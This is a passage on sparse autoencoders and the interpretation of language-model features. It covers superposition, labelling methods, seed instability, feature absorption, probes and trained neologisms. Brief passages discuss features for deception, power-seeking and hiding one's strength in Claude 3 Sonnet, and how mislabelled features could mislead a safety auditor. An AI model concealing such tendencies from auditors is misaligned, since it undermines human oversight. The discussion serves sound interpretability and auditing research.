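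Finding the mechanism depended heavily on what the researchers already knew. Nanda and colleagues could check every possible sum, and the mathematics of repeating patterns was two centuries old. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work on months, the AI company Goodfire acknowledges that the researchers would not have found the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers on circles. For a task that nobody knows how to do, researchers may have no right answers to check against and no suitable formula to try.

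## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

A sparse autoencoder finds only parts that recur in a model's activations, so it needs no correct answers to check against and no formula to test. Researchers turned to it around 2023, after trying to interpret networks one neuron at a time.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed studying image classifiers as biologists study cells under a microscope. They expected careful inspection to reveal meaningful features, and in InceptionV1 it often did, as with the curve detectors. But the same network also has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, like the one Räz mentions. This mixing is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue,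 web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and call a unit with a single meaning *monosemantic*.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network can store more features in a layer than the layer has numbers by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, an input with one feature also registers slightly on others. This interference seldom matters if each feature is rarely present.

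*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. The same arrangement works for three kinds of text. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the directions for Korean text, citations and dialogue are 120 degrees apart:

| Input | Activation | Reading for Korean | Reading for citation | Reading for dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
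| Citation | (0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dialogue | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Citation in Korean | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the next layer treats negative readings as zero, it reads the first three inputs perfectly and the fourth at half strength. An input with all three features would have the activation (0, 0), so the next layer would detect none of them. The first neuron has the value 0.5 for both Korean text and citations, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic.

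Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five in a pentagon, where a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. They say it is unclear how far this applies to real networks.

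A layer's capacity is still limited. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear map to always recover a layer's features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still responded to more than one feature. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average penalty for wrong predictions is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the second arrangement. The team gave up on building models whose neurons each have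 one meaning and looked for ways to extract features from ordinary models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The *encoder* turns an activation *x* into a strength for each feature:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … .

Each *d*ᵢ is a vector of length 1, the feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights *w*, the directions *d* and the constants *b* to reduce the loss

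*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the *reconstruction loss*, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which raises the loss when many features are active. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ.

As an example, take activations of two numbers and an autoencoder with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that training has produced the encoder

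*f*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *f*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − 1.5*x*₁), *f*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2),

and that the decoder's constant is zero. For the activation (3.1, 3.9), the first two strengths are zero and the third is 5, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A different encoder could have rebuilt the activation exactly from the first two features. With λ = 0.1, the losses are:

| Description of (3.1, 3.9) | Reconstruction loss | Sparsity penalty | Total |
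|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 3.1 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The one-feature description has the lower loss even though it is slightly wrong. Researchers use the penalty on the assumption that the model's activations are sums of a few parts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares this version with the Top-K variant, in which the researcher instead sets the maximum number of features that can be active at once.

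### From a one-layer model to Claude

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as the activation had numbers. By an automated score, the features were far more interpretable than neurons or the directions that older statistical methods produced. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

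A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a longer study of a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096. Adam Jermyn, a team member, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, where a score above 8 meant fairly interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even guess what it represented. One rater from the team is weak evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. Given a description of a feature, Claude could pick out the words that the feature made more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by guessing.

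*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and together these features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

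One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Japanese and other languages, and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its highest observed strength while the model answered unrelated questions, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This intervention, called *steering*, tests whether a feature affects behaviour in the way its label suggests.

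Their most informative demonstrations involved code. One feature was active on names of functions that add two numbers. When the researchers forced it on while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 and described the function as returning a sum. Another feature was active on errors. Forcing it on made the model produce an error message for correct code, and forcing it strongly negative made the model output what faulty code would have produced without the fault.

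### Features nobody had thought to test for

The best early example of a surprise came from base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one that responded more to letters and another that responded more to digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because the model receives neighbouring digits as a single token, so a token made of digits will not be followed by another digit.

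The third feature followed no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues eventually noticed that one of the strings it responded to most, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces. They decoded other strings and found that the feature responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

A probe could have found this distinction if a researcher had collected examples of both kinds of string, but probably no one would have thought to do so without a hint. As with the trigonometry in the addition networks, feature discovery found something researchers had overlooked, but not a concept that only machines have.

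Unexpected features are harder to find in a dictionary of 34 million, because nobody can read them all. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched it by writing a prompt about a topic and seeing which features were active. Sometimes they asked Claude to write a set of examples, such as AI systems pretending to be good, and kept the features active on all of them. They found features for deception, flattery, seeking power and hiding one's strength. The autoencoder was not given a list of concepts, but the researchers searched for concepts they already had in mind, and this shaped what they found. They also warn that a feature for lying does not show that a model lies, since any model trained on novels will represent lies.

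### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered directions. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. It treats concepts as descriptions in natural language, so by this standard a feature is interpretable only if someone can put it into words.

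With thousands of features, the someone is usually another language model. The standard method comes from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who developed it for neurons in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They ran the model on 50,000 fragments of text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded how active the feature was on every token.
2. They showed GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the highest activations and asked it what the feature responds to.
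3. They gave this label to GPT-3.5, which had not seen the activations, and asked it to predict them for ten other fragments. Five of these had high activations and five were random.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that the label predicts them perfectly, and 0 that it is no help.

They published the results for the first five features in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

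| GPT-4's label, abridged | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The label "legal terms" predicts the feature poorly, although it sounds like a clear concept. The highest-scoring label lists unrelated things. The score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, and a feature can be predictable without being monosemantic.

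The scores also depend on the choice of test fragments. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, the scores fell considerably, though the features still scored higher than the alternatives. The scores fell partly because ten random fragments rarely contain anything that strongly activates a rare feature. But Bricken and colleagues point out that mixing the strongest examples with random ones mainly tests whether a label distinguishes strong activity from none, so they sampled from the whole range of activity instead.

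### How labels mislead

A label based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit its weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens when the feature was strongly active, but only 25% when it was barely active. The label is still useful, because strong activations have more effect on the model's output. But Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who reads only the top examples.

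The choice of text to search for examples can also mislead researchers. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a given direction seemed to share a clear meaning, but when the researchers used a different dataset, the same direction seemed to mean something else. If a feature responds to both recipes and chemistry instructions, a researcher who searches only cookbooks will think it is a recipe feature. As with Räz's shiny tube, more examples from the same source would not reveal that the label is wrong. Sparse autoencoder features can be mislabeled in the same way, because their labels also come from a sample of text.

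Templeton and colleagues tried to rule out rival labels for their code-error feature. It first responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program, which suggested "typo" or "Python error". It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it did not detect typos in general. It did respond to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and to correctly spelt code that divided by zero. Testing millions of features this way would take far more work than asking a language model to label them.

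A label may fit every example that activates a feature and still be too broad. The usual checks measure *specificity*, or how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples for each of four hand-picked features, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and the strongest activations matched their labels well. They found it much harder to measure *sensitivity*, or how often the feature is active when the concept is present. That requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and the feature may represent something narrower than its label.

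Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responds only to apostrophes, but not to all of them. Separate features cover those in words like "we'll" and "don't". For safety work, such a mismatch between a feature and its label could be serious. If a feature labelled "deception" covers only one kind of deception, or only discussions of it, an auditor who sees that it is inactive might wrongly conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone.

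Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. In their example, three features are active on every tiger, but one is also active on cars. A search for features that match "tiger" will find that one, but someone labelling it from the inputs that activate it would not call it "tiger". Searching for a known concept and labelling an unknown feature can therefore give different answers about the same autoencoder. They add that a feature is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. If a language had a single word for tigers and cars, its speakers would consider this feature monosemantic.

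Some features may have no sensible label on their own. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that language models represent quantities such as temperature and age along curves, and that an autoencoder often covers such a curve with many features, each active on one stretch. A label for a single stretch can be meaningless or, worse, plausible but wrong. They recommend looking for groups of features that tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, before interpreting any of them.

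### What happens to features without a clear label

Researchers leave many features out before they rate the rest. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 of their 4,096 features that were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature whose activity varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were inactive across 10 million tokens. Features that are never active are probably wasted capacity rather than hidden concepts, but a rare feature could be what an auditor wants to find.

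Other concepts never get a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion live features before it has one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model's knowledge of a borough may still be there, spread over several broader features, just as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City, but nobody would find that knowledge by reading the features' labels.

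The part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild has no label. Cunningham and colleagues measured its importance by replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the rebuilt versions. The model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between picking each next token from 25 equally likely options and picking it from 40.

Some features are active and matter to the model's computation, but their labels score poorly. Bricken and colleagues found that some odd features in a small dictionary, such as one that responded to every word beginning with a particular token, made more sense when a larger dictionary split them by context. Others may be errors of the method. But if a feature represented something for which people have no concept, its label would also score poorly. This possibility is why Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as properties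 that people understand. They suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet recognises.

Automatic labelling cannot distinguish such a feature from a useless one, because the second language model cannot predict the activations of either. The base64 feature that responds to encoded text might well have scored badly too before someone decoded the strings.

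## Whether the discovered features are the model's own

A feature that nobody can label is evidence of a machine concept only if it comes from the model and not from the autoencoder. Many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a single correct list of a model's features, which an auditor could then check in full. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain that such a list must be unique and complete, and that its features must be atomic, meaning that none of them divides into smaller ones.

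### Same data, different features

A *seed* determines the random numbers from which an autoencoder starts training. If the features belong to the model, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 features and trained on the same text in the same order, with only the seeds differing.

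The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active, and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

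Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, while making them larger reduced it. Older ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than Top-K ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

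Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a single training run evidently misses some interpretable features that another run would find. So an auditor who fails to find a feature in one dictionary has learned rather little about the model.

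### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell when a feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when the smaller dictionary already represented that information, because the reconstruction then included it twice.

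Small feature dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were unlike anything in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

The sparsity penalty causes a different fault in large dictionaries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate directions at right angles. A small autoencoder might learn those six. It needs two active features to reconstruct a blue square in which each property has strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A larger autoencoder has room for nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. A single "blue square" feature, halfway between the blue and square directions, reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The nine features therefore give a lower loss, even though the network has only six.

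Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke the feature for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of a feature's parts could pick the feature's own label from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may leave out a good deal of the "Einstein" feature.

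Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they didn't test dictionaries as large as those Templeton and colleagues made for Claude.

### Features with holes in them

Lowering the penalty in the same way can make a feature unreliable. Because "short" starts with S, an autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to its feature for "short" and switch off the general "starts with S" feature whenever that word appears. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*.

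Researchers first tested an autoencoder on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the researchers changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's version of the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present. This is called absorption. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this set-up, so better training would not remove it.

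The researchers then studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. One autoencoder had a feature that detected words starting with S fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, was 0.81. But the feature was inactive on "short", which the model could spell, and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. This effect mostly disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

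Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The label "starts with S" fits its feature awkwardly, because the exceptions depend on which words happened to get their own features. A "deception" feature could likewise fail to activate on a kind of deception common enough to have its own feature.

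### Interpretable features without a trained model

An automated label score is supposed to show that a feature means something. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured this score on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. To score a feature's label, they showed a language model passages with certain words marked and asked whether the feature was active on those words.

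In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. The random version probably scores well because it still processes a given word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can easily label it.

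Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. The gap in label scores between the two kinds of network was also wider for small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess networks than from random ones. Trained models do seem to contain learned features, but a good label score isn't enough to identify them.

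In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested feature discovery on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But the Top-K design recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

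This test may be harder than the real task, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than the 80 to 320 that the researchers allowed in the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma layer. Still, the test shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

For Gemma itself, where nobody knows the true features, they trained autoencoders in which some of the parts stayed at or near their random starting values:

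| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" covers quite different restrictions. In one version, the directions could not move at all. In another, which did especially well, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. That lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that started at right angles to it, so training can still shape it considerably. The table is therefore good evidence that these tests are too easy, but weaker evidence that full training achieves nothing.

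### Every design assumes a shape

What a method finds also depends on the shape of the units it allows, as with InceptionV1's curve detectors. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analyze this dependence for the main autoencoder designs by identifying where in activation space each design allows a feature to be active.

A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along a single direction, with "mild" running from 10 to 25 degrees. A ReLU feature that covers all of "mild" must also be active on everything hotter or everything colder, so no single feature can isolate it. Zhang and colleagues show that several features can sometimes do this together. If one is active above 10 and another below 25, only mild temperatures activate both. But if a set of ReLU features are all active at two points, they are also all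 active everywhere on the straight line between them. So if a concept's activations form a ring, any set of features that are all active on the whole ring are also all active on everything inside it.

Top-K features can have more flexible regions, because whether one is active depends on how strong the others are. But the design activates the same number of features for every input, which implicitly assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. This seems to be false for language models, which represent the truth of a statement along one dimension and the days of the week on a circle, which takes two. Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder called SpaDE that drops both assumptions, and report that it found concepts the others had missed. They don't claim that it suits every model.

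The curves that Bhalla and colleagues describe affect the model's behaviour. When they moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. An autoencoder could give each stretch of such a curve its own feature, or it could represent the whole curve with a few features that together span the space the curve lies in. In practice, they found that autoencoders do an untidy mixture of both.

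They suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between seeds. One autoencoder might have a feature for Monday to Wednesday and another a feature for Tuesday to Thursday. Both would describe the same circle correctly, but Paulo and Belrose's matching could count the features as different. This explanation is plausible for weekdays and temperatures, but it's less obvious how it would apply to abbreviated country names in court citations.

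### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the original hope that the discovered features are the model's own. The paper assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list of *M*, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the features to be recovered from the sum. It proves that if the inputs include enough combinations of features, the list is unique in a strong sense. Any smaller list that still describes every activation exactly must use at least 2*K* features for some inputs.

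They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone. That takes the invented word plus a second word that means "without the pavement", which is no shorter than using "tree" and "pavement".

The proof doesn't show that real models satisfy the assumption. But the theory also implies that an autoencoder with too few features will recover the most common atomic features first, and that larger ones will add rarer features to those. This can be tested. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single list of numbers:

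- About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger size.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.
- On spelling, geography and biological species, the largest two sizes were best at recovering both general and specific concepts. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then came back when it grew further.

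The last result is the most interesting, because the account of splitting and absorption does not predict that a lost general feature will return. This result depends on choosing a suitable level of sparsity, which may be why Chanin and colleagues saw absorption get worse in larger dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data partly fit the theory, since the autoencoders recovered mostly the common directions. But those dictionaries had room for all 3,200 directions and still missed most of them.

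Dictionaries may also agree because of the text itself. Heap and colleagues' random networks also yielded features for common words, and those features would probably persist across sizes too. Running the three tests on a randomised model would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model learned.

### Stable features and useful ones

In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Thomas Fel and others got autoencoders to learn much more similar dictionaries across training runs by requiring each feature's direction to be a mixture of real activations.

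Stability is desirable, but dictionaries can easily agree for reasons unrelated to the model. If researchers froze the directions at the same random values in every run, the dictionaries would agree perfectly. Sharing only the starting seed is a milder version of this, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders in its public collection, Gemma Scope, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to an earlier study's success in matching features across layers in that collection.

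Others doubt that features need to be unique. Anyone can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and lightness. Both descriptions are accurate, and which is better depends on whether the person is building a screen or choosing paint. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. That is enough for an auditor who wants leads to follow, but not for one who wants to check a complete list of features and certify that none is dangerous. The prospect of such a check was part of the appeal of finding the model's own features.

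### Known concepts: probes against features

If usefulness is the standard, features should be compared with simpler tools. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to detect words starting with it, then compared each probe with the most similar autoencoder feature. The features varied widely in quality, but no autoencoder matched the probes. Very sparse autoencoders had features that missed many words, while the features of less sparse ones responded to many wrong words. Using two features instead of one helped when a letter was split between them, such as one for "L" and another for "l", so comparing a probe with a single feature is not always fair.

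Broader comparisons in 2025 also favoured simple methods. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested ways of detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma models, and autoencoders were not competitive at either task. One of the best detectors was the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. No method steered the models better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

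In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features in conditions where they expected them to help, such as when there were few labelled examples, many wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The features beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes restricted to autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

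The loss function explains much of this. Suppose harmful intent shifts an activation by only 0.05 along some direction and λ is 0.1, as in the earlier example. If the autoencoder leaves the shift out, the reconstruction loss rises by 0.05² = 0.0025. If it uses a feature to represent the shift exactly, the sparsity penalty rises by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The total loss is therefore lower if it leaves the shift out. A probe has no such trade-off, because its training penalises only mistakes about harmful intent. If other factors cause little variation along that direction, a shift of 0.05 can be enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

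A probe can also use the whole activation, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it can combine any number of directions. But its advantage comes from the labels, so faults in the labels also affect the probe. If every harmful request in the training examples is also rude, the probe may detect rudeness, much as "red" and "triangle" became entangled in Nicolson and colleagues' experiment.

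### Unknown concepts

In *Position* (2025), Kenny Peng and his co-authors proposed that researchers use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and other methods, such as probes, to act on known ones. They argued that the disappointing results all concerned known concepts and so didn't count against using autoencoders for discovery.

The evidence for using probes on known concepts is strong, since it comes from several teams and different tasks. The case for discovery is less settled. The comparisons that autoencoders lost to probes used known concepts, so they didn't measure how well autoencoders find unknown ones. The feature for base64 that encodes text and the curve detectors missing from the earlier catalogue are real successes. But Korznikov and colleagues tested discovery directly, using artificial data built from directions that only the researchers knew, and most autoencoder designs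 failed. They failed mainly on rare features, which matters because an auditor may care most about something the model does rarely.

The two methods can also work in sequence. Once a researcher has identified a possible concept from a feature, they can collect examples of it and train a probe, which might catch some of the cases the feature misses. The examples have to come from a source other than the feature, because a probe trained to predict when the "starts with S" feature is active would copy the feature's errors, such as treating "short" as a word that doesn't start with S.

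### Human concepts by design

Some researchers have responded to these problems by deciding in advance what the features will be. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) listed visual attributes such as blond hair, sitting, a coffee cup and a boat. They wrote about 1,500 prompts that combined these attributes and recorded how the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents each prompt. Their autoencoder reserves ten numbers for each concept and sets them to zero unless the prompt contains that concept. Training finds one set of ten values per concept and a decoder that turns the values into the model's representation of the prompt.

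The researchers could change the picture without rewriting the prompt by swapping the values for brown hair with those for blond hair. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they checked, including in combinations missing from the training prompts. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture.

The design guarantees that each set of numbers has a human name, but concepts that always appear together in the training prompts could still become entangled. A concept missing from the list gets no numbers of its own, so its contribution is either mixed into the values for other concepts or left out of the reconstruction.

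## New words for machine concepts

An English label such as "deception" suggests everything people associate with deception, whether or not those associations fit the feature. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines sort the world differently, so they propose inventing new words, or *neologisms*. These would name machine concepts that people want to learn and human concepts that people want to teach a model.

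### Why a borrowed word can mislead

Hewitt and colleagues use the "sentiment neuron" as an example. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation in a language network that tracked fairly well whether a sentence was positive or negative. "Sentiment" is a reasonable label, but it suggests that the neuron separates positive from negative sentences the same way people do. Hewitt and colleagues would call it *sentiment*ₘ, with the M for machine, as a reminder that it only overlaps with the human concept and that researchers still have to find out where the two differ. They think researchers are biased towards seeing human-like things in networks. If researchers had really found a model's concept of safety, they ask, wouldn't the teams that train models to be safe be using it?

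They also argue that words tend to have a useful level of detail. No language has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because nobody would use it twice, and few words are as vague as "thing". Similarly, a full account of a network's computations is too detailed to be very useful, and a test score leaves out too much. Words can also be combined. Anyone who knows "house" and "boat" can make sense of "houseboat", and a new word for a model's concept of good could be used in a request for "a *good*ₘ answer, but short".

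A new name may do little to reduce bias if it still contains the old word. People who read "*sentiment*ₘ" every day could easily stop noticing the subscript.

### Training a word

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The method of Hewitt and colleagues changes nothing else in the model:

1. They add a word to the vocabulary and give it an embedding, which starts as random numbers or as a copy of an existing word's.
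2. They write prompts that contain the word. Each comes with a chosen response, which shows the concept, and a rejected response, which doesn't.
3. They freeze the rest of the model and adjust the new embedding *e* to

minimise over *e* the average of *L*(*x*, *y*₊, *y*₋),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₊ the chosen response and *y*₋ the rejected one. A common choice for the penalty is *L* = −ln(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)). Here *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The penalty is 0.69 at the start, when *m* is 0, and falls to 0.13 when *m* reaches 2.

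Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

They tried this on a Gemma model with three concepts.

To control the length of responses, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in prompts such as "Ensure that the response is between 400–600 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions when the prompt used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

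**Diversity.** Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different responses to each instruction, and the training favoured each response over the one before it. The researchers then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses far more varied.

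**The model's own idea of a good answer.** Gemma answered each question several times, scored its own answers, and was trained to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. After training, it gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely *good*ₘ" answers and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not *good*ₘ" ones. The training data had not included the negative phrase, and when the researchers used it in a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one.

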